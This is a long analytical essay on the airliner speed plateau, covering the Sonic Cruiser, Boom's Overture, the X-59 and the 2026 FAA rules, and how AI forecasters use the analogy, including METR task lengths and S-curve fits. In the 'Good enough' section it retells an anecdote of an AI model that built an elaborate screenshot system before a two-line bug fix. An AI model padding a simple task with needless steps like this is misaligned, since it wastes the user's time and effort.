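The Sonic Cruiser flies 14% faster than the ordinary jet but shortens the journey, including time on the ground, by only 7%. Doubling the jet's speed to 1,140 mph halves the flight time but shortens the journey by 27%. To halve the journey, an aircraft would have to cover the 3,450 miles in 32 minutes, at about 6,600 mph. Even with only three hours on the ground, doubling the speed would cut the journey by just a third.

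An hour less in airport queues would save these passengers more time than the Sonic Cruiser, and it would do so on every aircraft.

### What an hour is worth

One way to judge whether a faster flight is worth its price is to divide the extra fare by the hours it saves. A passenger who pays $100 more to save 45 minutes is paying about $133 an hour. Governments publish estimates of what travellers' time is worth, mainly to judge whether projects such as new runways are worth building. The FAA's *Treatment of Time* recommends $36.10 an hour for personal air travel and $63.20 for business travel, in 2015 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by 40% by 2026, according to US Inflation Calculator, so those values are now about $51 and $89.

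At these rates, the 45 minutes saved are worth $38 to a leisure passenger and $66 to a business passenger. The three hours saved at 1,140 mph are worth about $150 and $270. A supersonic fare $300 above the ordinary one works out to about $100 per hour saved. This is more than the FAA's central value for business travellers but within its range, which has an upper limit of about $106 in 2026 prices.

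These figures are rough, and the FAA derives them from incomes rather than from what passengers actually pay for speed. EUROCONTROL's *Passenger value of time* gives official European values of €50 to €84 an hour for business travel in 2022 prices. For leisure travel, the values range from less than €9 in a British study to about €61 in a French one. At the British value, a leisure passenger would pay about €6 to save 45 minutes.

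The extra fuel alone might have cost less than the saved time was worth. Suppose the fuel for one passenger costs $100 at ordinary speed. If the Sonic Cruiser burns 11% more than the slower design, as Boeing's 10% figure implies, the extra fuel costs $11, well below the $38 that the saved time is worth to a leisure passenger. If it burns 40% more, as Airbus expected, the extra fuel costs $40, slightly more than the time is worth.

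A shorter flight also saves the airline money. U.S. airlines spent $100.76 per minute of operation in 2024, according to Airlines for America, of which $33.06 was for fuel. At the remaining $67.70 a minute, a flight 45 minutes shorter saves about $3,000, or $13 a seat on a 225-seat aircraft. Some of that saving is doubtful because an airline pays for its aircraft whether they are flying or parked, so it gains on that part only if it can fit in more flights.

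The Sonic Cruiser's speed could have been useful on some long routes. Taking two hours off the 13-hour flight from New York to Tokyo would have let one aircraft fly there and back within 24 hours (Taylor 2002, *Boeing's Amazing Sonic Cruiser*). On other routes the shorter flight would have been a nuisance. Some flights from Asia would have reached London's Heathrow airport hours before it opened at 5 a.m., and passengers flying overnight from New York to Europe would have lost an hour's sleep, so they might have preferred the slower flight.

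### The airlines' choice and September 2001

Airline executives praised the Sonic Cruiser in 2001. Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic expected to order three to six, and Gordon Bethune of Continental called it the most exciting thing he had seen from Boeing in 50 years. Field wrote in *Airline Business* that spring that such praise was understandable from people who were far from placing an order and might never place one.

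The attacks of 11 September 2001 deepened a slump that had already begun. By late 2002, Taylor reports, world air traffic had fallen by nearly 11% in two years. Stanford University puts the airlines' losses at $13 billion in 2001 and $11.3 billion in 2002. The slump was especially severe among business travellers, the Sonic Cruiser's best customers. They were flying less and paying cut-rate fares, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002). In 2001 Boeing's marketing vice-president, Randy Baseler, had suggested that higher fares would help to pay for the extra fuel, but by March 2002 the head of the project, Walt Gillette, was saying that the aircraft would not need higher fares.

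In October 2002 Boeing brought potential customers to Seattle to discuss the choice. None rated a cruise speed of Mach 0.96 to 0.98 highly. Alan Mulally, who ran Boeing's airliner business, blamed the economic cycle and what he called the "terrorist overhang", according to FlightGlobal. The slower design promised operating costs per seat 15 to 20% below the 767's, which was easier to sell to an airline close to bankruptcy.

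Boeing probably dropped the Sonic Cruiser when it did because of the slump, but there are reasons to doubt that the project would have survived in better times. In mid-2001, before the attacks, Airbus was already reporting that airlines mostly wanted operating costs 10 to 15% lower. Airbus was Boeing's competitor, but Boeing's own customers said much the same a year later. Taylor also reports that after more than a year of work Boeing still had not established how much airlines would value extra speed. According to Norris, Gillette said in November 2002 that building the economical aircraft first did not rule out a Sonic Cruiser, but Boeing never went back to it, even after traffic recovered.

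The evidence from the later years is harder to interpret, though, because fuel prices climbed to a peak in 2008. Some people also suspected that Boeing had announced the Sonic Cruiser partly to distract attention from the A380 and its own cancelled 747 variant. If so, Boeing's decision to drop it is weaker evidence of what airlines wanted. But Boeing carried out two rounds of wind-tunnel tests and five rounds of customer meetings, which suggests that it was at least seriously interested.

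In January 2003, Boeing (2003) described the Sonic Cruiser's replacement as a 200- to 250-seat airliner that would fly at speeds similar to those of the existing 777 and 747.

### Buyers who pay for speed

Some people value their time far above the official averages. Near the end of Concorde's career, a return ticket across the Atlantic cost $10,000 to $12,000, according to AVweb. Concorde saved about three and a half hours each way, so every extra $1,000 a passenger paid each way, compared with a slower flight, came to nearly $290 per hour saved.

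Private jets are the best current example. Bombardier's Global 8000, a business jet, has a top speed of Mach 0.95. Canada certified it in November 2025, the United States in December and, according to Bombardier, Europe in January 2026. Bombardier calls it the fastest civilian aircraft since Concorde. AIAA's *Bombardier’s Global 8000 Achieves FAA Certification as Fastest Civil Jet in Decades* (2025) gives the speed as 729 mph, but that is Mach 0.95 at sea level. In the cold air where jets cruise, Mach 0.95 is about 627 mph. Bombardier advertises a range of 8,000 nautical miles, but because of the drag near Mach 1, an owner cannot expect to fly that far at top speed.

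A manufacturer can sell speed to these buyers more easily than to an airline, because the person who pays for the aircraft is often the one who saves the time, and nobody has to fill 200 seats at a higher fare. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, lists the value of business aircraft passengers' time as €153 an hour, about two to three times its figures for ordinary business travellers. Airlines supplied that estimate in 2012, so it is not strong evidence.

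Speed is also only part of what the owner buys. On the 3,450-mile trip, flying at 627 mph instead of 570 saves 33 minutes. If the owner drives straight to the aircraft and spends two hours on the ground instead of the airline passenger's five, the journey takes 8 hours 3 minutes even at 570 mph. The airline passenger would have to fly at about 1,140 mph to match that. The popularity of private jets therefore shows that some people will pay a great deal to save time, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would pay for a faster aircraft.

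### Why schedules got longer

Airlines now schedule more time for many flights than they did in the 1960s. According to BBC Worklife's *Why Airlines Make Flights Longer on Purpose*, the scheduled time from New York to Los Angeles has risen from five hours to more than six, and from New York to Washington it has risen from 45 minutes to 75.

A flight from New York to Houston took 2 hours 37 minutes in 1973 and over an hour longer in 2016. Flying more slowly to save fuel cannot account for most of that increase, though it is a common explanation and the one that Business Insider's *Flights take longer now than they did 40 years ago* (2016) gives. Over the roughly 1,400 miles between the cities, slowing from Mach 0.87, the 707's fastest cruise, to Mach 0.80 adds only 13 minutes. An airline pilot writing in Smithsonian magazine likewise estimated that the fastest and most economical settings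 differed by 10 to 15 minutes on a flight to New York.

Most of the recent increase in scheduled flight times came from slower taxiing and from padding, the extra minutes that airlines add to the timetable so that more flights count as on time. In *Where did the time go?*, Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018) studied 43 million American domestic flights on routes that the same airlines served throughout 1997 to 2017. Scheduled times rose by 8.1%, and taxiing and padding each explained about 45% of the increase. The average time in the air rose only from 120.6 to 121.9 minutes, although the period included the fuel price peak of 2008.

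No comparable study covers the decades before 1997, and single routes can be misleading. American Airlines scheduled 6 hours for one New York to Los Angeles flight in 1996 and 6 hours 36 minutes in 2010, but flights on that route were down to 6 hours 15 minutes by 2019, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Changes in the Duration of Selected Scheduled Flights, 1996-2019*.

The extra time, at most 36 minutes, would have cancelled most of the time a Sonic Cruiser could save on the same route. Airlines evidently accepted longer scheduled times to improve punctuality. Competition may limit the added time. Zhang and colleagues found that scheduled times tended to fall when another airline joined a route and to rise when one left.

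## Boom's Overture and the new rules: can airliner speed rise again?

If airliner speed stopped rising because of cost and noise, cheaper technology or different rules could start it rising again. Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, is counting on both. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 (about 1,120 mph) and 60,000 feet, without afterburners. Boom estimates that it would fly from New York to London in about four hours, half an hour longer than Concorde took. Overture has not flown yet, but in September 2026 National Geographic reported that Boom was aiming for a first commercial flight in 2030.

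### Boom's explanation of the plateau

Boom argues in *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* that governments built large supersonic airliners to requirements set for prestige, before the technology could make them efficient. The United States then banned supersonic flight over land in 1973. Small supersonic business jets would have been the natural next step, but business jets fly 75% of their miles over land, so the ban removed most of the reason to buy one. Manufacturers turned to fuel efficiency instead. Boom says that carbon-fibre structures, modern aerodynamics and turbofans now make a small supersonic airliner profitable at business-class fares. It estimates a market of over 1,000 aircraft, even without supersonic flight over land.

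The first part of this account fits Concorde's history well, but the part about the ban is weaker. Pan American and TWA dropped their Concorde reservations in January 1973, before the ban took effect, although the FAA had proposed the ban three years earlier. Boom also suspects that the ban was really meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, because a government worried about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason for the ban. In 1973 researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight.

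If Boom's estimate is right and airlines would buy over 1,000 supersonic aircraft for ocean routes alone, the ban cannot be what stopped other manufacturers from building one.

### The XB-1 and Mach cutoff

Boom tested some of its ideas on the XB-1, a one-seat jet about a third of Overture's size. On its first supersonic flight, in January 2025, it reached Mach 1.122, or 750 mph, at about 35,000 feet, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boom Supersonic*. The XB-1 went supersonic six times, and nobody on the ground heard a boom. It used old General Electric military engines, so the flights provided little evidence about Overture's fuel consumption.

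The booms failed to reach the ground because of an effect called Mach cutoff. Each part of an aircraft's shock wave travels forwards and down through the air. In still air, its angle below the horizontal, φ, follows from

cos φ = a ÷ V,

where a is the speed of sound at that height and V is the aircraft's speed. V stays the same all the way down, but a rises as the air gets warmer, so the path becomes flatter. If a reaches V before the shock wave reaches the ground, the path levels out and bends upwards again.

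An aircraft flying at 720 mph where the speed of sound is 660 mph is at Mach 1.09. Its shock wave turns back upward at about 15,000 feet, where sound also travels at 720 mph on a standard day. Sound travels at 760 mph at ground level, so the aircraft could fly at up to 760 mph, or Mach 1.15, without its boom reaching the ground.

Boom calls the technique Boomless Cruise and gives its speed as Mach 1.1 to 1.3. The upper end requires hot air near the ground or a headwind. A headwind lets the aircraft fly faster through the air, but not over the ground, because the limit applies to the shock wave's speed along the ground. The table assumes calm air at 59°F at ground level and compares the limit with an ordinary jet flying at 560 mph.

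| Wind at cruising height | Fastest Mach number without a boom | Speed over the ground (mph) | Ordinary jet's speed over the ground (mph) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mph headwind | 1.27 | 760 | 480 | 58% |
| None | 1.15 | 760 | 560 | 36% |
| 80 mph tailwind | 1.03 | 760 | 640 | 19% |
| Over 100 mph tailwind | none above Mach 1 | – | – | – |

Aerospace America reports that Boomless Cruise would make flights over land up to 50% faster. On these figures, flights would gain the full 50% only against a fairly strong headwind. Eastbound flights across the United States, which often have a tailwind, would gain much less. In still air, a 2,450-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles would take 3 hours 13 minutes in cruise instead of 4 hours 22 minutes.

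Pilots would also need good forecasts of wind and temperature along the whole route. An aircraft makes its loudest booms, called focus booms, when it accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply. These affect a small area for a short time, and the FAA does not propose to regulate them.

### NASA's X-59

NASA is trying to make the boom quieter instead of keeping it from reaching the ground. An ordinary supersonic aircraft produces separate shock waves at its nose, wings, engine inlets and tail. The stronger ones catch up with the weaker ones on the way down and merge into two sharp jumps in pressure, which people hear as a double bang. The X-59, a research aircraft that Lockheed Martin built for NASA, is shaped to keep the shock waves weak and spread out, so they arrive as a gentler rise in pressure. Its nose is so long that the pilot cannot see over it and relies on cameras and a screen. The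 engine is on top of the fuselage, which helps keep its shock waves away from the ground.

The X-59 first flew in October 2025. By early June 2026 it had made 15 subsonic flights and reached Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). The aircraft passed Mach 1 later that month, and witnesses described the sound as a "quiet thump".

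NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several American communities and ask residents what they think of the noise. The results should help the FAA and other regulators decide how loud a boom to allow. The booms will be much weaker than those over Oklahoma City in 1964.

Nicole Viola, an aerospace engineer at the Polytechnic University of Turin, told National Geographic that NASA's approach is a step ahead of Boom's because it would allow higher speeds over land. Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, replies that his method gets rid of the boom, while NASA's only makes it quieter. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center doubts that the X-59's shape can soften focus booms enough. They disagree partly about what the technology is for. Boom can use Mach cutoff on an airliner designed mainly for ocean routes, but crossing a continent at Mach 1.7 would require something like NASA's approach on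 a much bigger aircraft than the X-59.

### The rules in December 2026

On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to end the American ban. The order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the agency 180 days to repeal it and set an interim noise standard. It also gave the FAA 18 months to propose noise limits for take-off, landing and supersonic cruise, and 24 months to make them final. The FAA missed the first deadline, 3 December 2025. The timetable was ambitious. Rules for commercial drones took four years, according to *New York to Los Angeles in 3 hours*.

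The FAA announced its first proposal on 30 June 2026 and took comments until 17 August. The proposal would let civil aircraft fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States if the boom stays at or below 0.11 lb per square foot on the ground. That is less than a tenth of the 1.5 lb the agency would have allowed the American SST in cruise. The FAA based the limit on measurements of flights at Mach cutoff, which leave only a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. An operator would have to prove once that it could stay within the limit, and would not then need permission for each flight.

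This rule would allow Boom's method but not a boom like the X-59's if it exceeded the limit. The FAA says quieter booms need more research first. Aerospace America points out that the limit is based on pressure rather than loudness or annoyance, which NASA's surveys are meant to measure.

As of early December 2026, the FAA had not finalized the rule, so the ban was still in force. It also did not appear to have published its second proposal, on airport noise and supersonic cruise, which was due on 6 December. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* page, last updated in July, gives mid-2027 as the target for both final rules. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would also require the FAA to lift the ban.

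Even if the ban is lifted, the FAA must set airport noise standards before it can certify Overture or any other supersonic airliner. The agency does not expect any manufacturer to apply on the basis of the first rule alone. It assumes that five operators will seek to fly supersonic aircraft in the third to fifth years after the rule. The only savings it could quantify were $2.4 million in paperwork over five years, and it could not estimate the cost of avoiding the boom.

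The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, is also working on standards for both kinds of noise. In February 2025 its environmental committee endorsed a standard that would hold new supersonic aircraft to the same limits as modern subsonic jets at take-off and landing. The committee does not expect to finish a standard for quiet booms until 2031. European countries have their own restrictions on supersonic flight over land, which the American rule would not change. For several years, then, an airline could probably use Boomless Cruise only over the United States.

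### Orders and the engine

Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). Boeing had 122 reservations for the 2707, so Boom's total alone is weak evidence of eventual sales. United has agreed to take 15 Overtures if they meet its requirements, with options on another 35.

United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, no longer expects Boom's Overture to meet its 2029 target. "It's not going to happen in '29," he said in an interview released on 28 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026), he did not say whether he meant certification or the first passenger flight. Boom had earlier expected both in 2029.

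The main obstacle has been the engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Safran declined to take part. These companies know best what a new engine costs to develop and support, so their refusals are stronger evidence against Overture than the pre-orders are for it. But they may also have had more profitable work on engines for ordinary airliners.

Boom therefore decided to develop its own engine, Symphony, a turbofan with about 40,000 lb of thrust. Norris (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Engine Work Speeds Up After AI Boost*, describes a 42-foot housing with a spike in the inlet, like the cones on the SR-71. Supersonic flight is hard on the parts near the flame. An ordinary jet engine is hottest for a few minutes at take-off, while Boom Supersonic's *A Small Flame with Big Implications* explains that Symphony would be hottest in cruise, for hours at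 a time.

In November 2026 Boom first ran a prototype of the core, which contains the compressor, combustor and turbine. The prototype started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute. Scholl told Aviation Week that his team had put the chance of a start below 50%. Boom had earlier expected the core tests to produce thrust in early 2026. It now plans to test a complete engine in mid-2027, which would leave about three years to finish the engine, build and fly the airliner, and certify both. Concorde took nearly seven years from its first flight to its first passengers.

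### Turbines for data centres

Symphony's core will be used on the ground first. In December 2025 Boom unveiled Superpower, a 42-megawatt natural gas turbine that will generate electricity for AI data centres and share over 75% of its core parts with Symphony. In October 2026 Boom Supersonic (2026) announced a factory that will make 2 gigawatts of these turbines a year, or about 48 machines. It also lists an order for 1.21 gigawatts of generators to go with them, enough for about 29 turbines.

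Boom presents the turbine as a way to earn money and prove that the core is reliable before it carries passengers. This is plausible, because a power turbine also runs hot for long periods and can build up thousands of operating hours quickly. But it cannot test the fan, the supersonic inlet or the engine's behaviour at 60,000 feet.

Boom's plan to sell power turbines before airliners suggests that data-centre companies will pay for the engine core sooner, and with fewer conditions, than airlines will. A data-centre company loses revenue when it cannot get enough electricity from the grid, and it can use a turbine without certifying an airliner around it. An airline already has aircraft that can make the same trip. The comparison shows how hard it is to finance a supersonic airliner from its future customers alone, though these differences mean it is not a clean test of demand for speed.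 Military buyers solved this financing problem for the early jet airliners, but Boeing learned much more about building an airliner from the B-47 bomber than Boom can learn from a power turbine.

Success with the turbines could also hurt Overture. If Boom can sell every core it makes to data centres, it loses a sale each time it sets one aside for an aircraft.

### Could Overture make money?

Boom has not published enough data for outsiders to check its claim about fares, but the range equation gives a rough idea of what better technology could do. The Overture column below is an illustration that assumes a lift-to-drag ratio of 9, at the lower end of NASA's wind-tunnel results from the 1970s, and somewhat lower fuel consumption than Concorde's. It also assumes that structure and engines make up the same share of weight as on Concorde, so every pound of fuel saved becomes payload.

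| | Concorde | Overture (illustrative) | Modern subsonic airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 1,320 | 1,120 | 560 |
| Fuel per hour for each pound of thrust (lb) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 9 | 20 |
| Share of take-off weight burned in 3,450 miles | 34% | 29% | 14% |
| Payload fraction | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Fuel burned for each pound of payload (lb) | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

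Modest improvements would more than halve Concorde's fuel use per pound of payload, because Concorde's payload was so small. That supports Boom's argument that the first supersonic airliners came too early. But subsonic jets have improved too, and Overture would still burn nearly four times as much fuel per pound of payload as they do.

Fuel costs alone need not put business travellers off. If Overture burned 780 lb per seat between New York and London, a little under half of Concorde's figure, the fuel would cost about $350 at $3 a gallon. Business-class tickets on that route often cost thousands of dollars. A business-class bed takes up the floor space of about three economy seats, so its passenger accounts for far more fuel than the average. Passengers on a four-hour Overture flight can do without a bed, which would close much of the gap in fuel per passenger between Overture and subsonic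 business class.

The fare still cannot be much higher than business class. The FAA's central estimate of the value of business travellers' time makes the three hours saved across the Atlantic worth about $270. Some people would pay more, as they did on Concorde, but Boom needs enough of them to sell hundreds of aircraft. If the aircraft and engine cost $10 billion to develop, that is $10 million per aircraft spread over 1,000 aircraft, but $77 million over the present 130. Boom would also have to support its engines for decades, a cost that helped end Concorde's service.

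Flights over land would help Overture less than one might expect from the new rules. At 760 mph, it would need a lift-to-drag ratio 47% higher than at 1,120 mph to use the same fuel per mile, if its engines burned fuel at the same rate per pound of thrust. They would probably burn less at the lower speed, but the aircraft would be flying close to Mach 1, where Goodmanson and Romberg thought an airliner made the least sense. The 69 minutes saved between New York and Los Angeles would be worth about $100 to a business traveller.

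Airport noise could be a more serious problem than the sonic boom. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes noise as the one big problem the industry has yet to solve, even as regulators prepare to lift the ban. As Boeing found with the 2707, a quieter engine has to be bigger, and a wider engine adds drag at Mach 1.7. Boom has chosen a turbofan without afterburners partly to reduce noise. If the FAA adopts ICAO's standard, Overture will have to meet the noise limits for modern subsonic jets.

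On a full aircraft, burning 780 lb of fuel per seat would emit about 2,500 lb of carbon dioxide per passenger one way. Boom says Overture will be able to run entirely on sustainable aviation fuel, which can have much lower emissions over its life cycle. That fuel is scarce and expensive, though, and the same supply would carry many more people in subsonic aircraft. Burning it at 60,000 feet would still release water vapour and nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere.

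Even a successful Overture would hardly change the average speed of air travel. If Boom delivered 130 aircraft with 80 seats each, that would add 10,400 seats, compared with over a million on the 777s, 787s and A350s that airlines have already received. With 1,000 Overtures, about one long-haul seat in 15 would be supersonic, and nearly all of those would be for people who now fly business class.

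## What writers on AI infer from the airliner plateau

Writers often compare AI to airliner speed because airliner speed rose quickly for decades and then stopped rising. Two international reports use the comparison to illustrate how AI progress might stall. Two writers on computing use it to suggest that a technology can stop advancing once most people find it good enough. According to an essay about the speed record, every fast trend ends, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. Much of the argument depends on one measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a model can complete.

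### METR's measure of task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure rates a model by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a model's task length is h, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

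1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

METR found that the length of tasks the best AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A four-hour task is one that would take a person four hours, and models usually work several times faster. Unlike most office work, the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

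### Did physics stop airliners?

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four ways AI might develop, without giving probabilities. In one of them, "Progress Stalls", the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The historical analogue is passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 at about 500 knots (575 mph). Hobbs and colleagues attribute the plateau to "physical limitations such as the sound barrier" and the steep rise in drag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), repeats the scenario and the analogue but attributes the plateau to "practical limitations".

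The second wording fits the history better. Concorde showed that the sound barrier was not a physical limit on airliners. Drag rises steeply near Mach 1, and the resulting cost, together with the noise, kept other airliners below that speed. "Practical limitations" covers this but is vague, and "economic limit" would be more exact.

The wording matters because a reader who thinks that physics stopped airliners will look for a technical ceiling in AI and may overlook costs, buyers and regulation. Hobbs and colleagues write that AI could also stall because investment falls, the public becomes cautious or governments intervene. This scenario matches what happened to airliners more closely than their summary of airliner history does.

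Models have already passed the scenario's 2030 ceiling for software tasks. Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, assumed that task lengths would level off at double those of the time, which for software means four hours in 2030. In December 2025, two months before the OECD published the paper, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its list. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the model's task length as 4 hours 50 minutes. By February 2026 the best figure was about 12 hours, and in May METR warned that its tasks no longer gave reliable results above 16 hours.

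This rules out software stalling at the level described in the scenario, but not stalling later at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

METR's figures are also closer to a speed record than to a cruise speed, because they come from favourable conditions and require success only half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a success rate of 80%. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a task length of 26.7 hours. The figures for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, however, which would make the models look worse than they are.

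AI could level off in everyday work while benchmark results keep rising, just as airliner cruise speed levelled off some 16 years before the speed record did. METR's own tests support this possibility. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

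### Good enough

In a September 2014 conference talk, published as Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski told web designers a parable in which a Boeing engineer from 1965 sees the air travel of 2014. The engineer expects routine supersonic flight and perhaps a base on Mars, but finds the 787, which looks much like the 707 and is no faster. Cegłowski attributed this to rising costs, side effects such as the sonic boom, and the existing airliners being "good enough", since few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

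This account of airliners holds up better than the OECD's. Cegłowski then applied it to computing. Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip takes each second, had stopped rising around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but neither would. He thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it, and predicted that the internet in 2060 would be recognisably the same as it was in 2014.

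Cegłowski was right about clock speeds, since nobody sells a processor close to 20 GHz, but wrong about high performance. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. At that rate, it grew by a factor of over four million from 2014 to 2025. Developers achieved this largely by running huge numbers of chips side by side, which Cegłowski had mentioned only as a poor substitute for faster chips. Most people may indeed have been satisfied with their computers, but a few companies wanted far more computing power and could pay for it. His forecast for the internet covers another 34 years.

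In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the AI researcher Colin Raffel applies the same parable to AI. Raffel cites an estimate that training costs rise about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that suggest OpenAI's training costs are about $10 billion. Small models that run on a home computer are approaching the usefulness of the best models of late 2025 for writing software. Raffel also retells the story of a programmer who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to fix a simple display bug. The model built an elaborate system for taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better, and suggests that researchers work on shrinking models that are already good enough.

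The argument about cost is strong. A $10 billion cost that grows fivefold each year reaches $250 billion after two years and $1.25 trillion after three. Hobbs and colleagues give a slower rate, 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, which would bring it to about $220 billion after three years. Investors could not pay for many more years of growth at either rate.

AI progress could continue on a fixed budget, though. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold each year. Supersonic airliners had no comparable efficiency gains. Illustrative figures for Overture, half a century after Concorde, suggest it would use slightly less than half of Concorde's fuel per pound of payload. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that some of AI's efficiency gains may depend on growing budgets, so a freeze on spending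 could slow them too.

The idea of "good enough" is harder to carry over to AI. A faster aircraft can save at most six hours on a six-hour flight, and the passenger still arrives at the same place, whereas a better model can sometimes complete a task that a weaker one cannot do at all. Raffel asks whether people who want a taco recipe need a model that can settle mathematical conjectures. They don't, but mathematicians might, and whether developers keep improving the best models depends on what the most demanding customers will pay. Raffel limits the claim to some tasks and presents the comparison as a question.

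### An S-curve for AI

"All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is a common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander responded to it in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees with the slogan but points out that it gives no date for the slowdown. One of his examples is solar power, which kept growing even though forecasters predicted year after year that its growth was about to level off.

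Alexander describes the speed record as a series of three or four technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limit and the next replaced it. He says the last was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had the will to pay for anything better. He is right that the record stopped rising for lack of a buyer, but the SR-71, which set it, had turbojets.

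This history can mislead forecasters into expecting too little progress or too much. Propeller aircraft speeds were levelling off in 1939, and anyone who thought the trend had ended would not have foreseen the jet. A forecaster in 1965 who expected another new technology to keep the record rising would also have been wrong.

Alexander's main target is a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

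h = γ ÷ (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂)).

Here h is task length, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. This kind of curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling cannot be much higher than four and a half hours.

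Ge and colleagues also tried a second model, which multiplies a system's basic ability by the boost it gets from step-by-step reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The model roughly matches METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough. They prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look like unbroken rapid growth until the last one passes its inflection point. Propellers and jets produced a similar pattern in the speed record, although the jet replaced the propeller instead of multiplying its effect.

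The first curve was out of date when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, because METR had already listed Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, with a task length of 4 hours 50 minutes. Later that month METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its task length as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's figure would have given about four hours by then, so even the low end of the interval was ahead of the exponential trend. METR (2026) acknowledges that enlarging its set of tasks in January slightly changed what it was measuring.

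Progress did not level off after July either, at least on tasks that a computer can check. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit for the model. In November, METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks of this kind.

The first curve failed partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in task length. A prediction of 13 minutes for a model with a task length of one minute then counts the same as a prediction of 2 hours 12 minutes for one with a task length of two hours, although the first is wrong by a factor of 13 and the second by 10%. The most recent models therefore determined almost the whole shape of the curve.

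*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) also describes a more general problem, which is that data from the growth phase contain little information about what will eventually slow the growth. In a standard S-curve, the proportional growth rate varies with 1 − h ÷ γ, where h is the current level and γ is the ceiling. When h is 1, a curve with a ceiling of 100 grows at 99% of its initial rate, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 99.9%. Real data are far too noisy to tell the two curves apart at that stage.

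Alexander is somewhat unfair to the paper. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also concluded that AI progress was "plateauing or possibly linear", and the results for the next two Anthropic models METR listed contradicted that.

### Alexander's rule for trends nobody understands

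Alexander says that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who does not, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, one simple version gives the chance that it ends within the next t years as

t ÷ (T + t).

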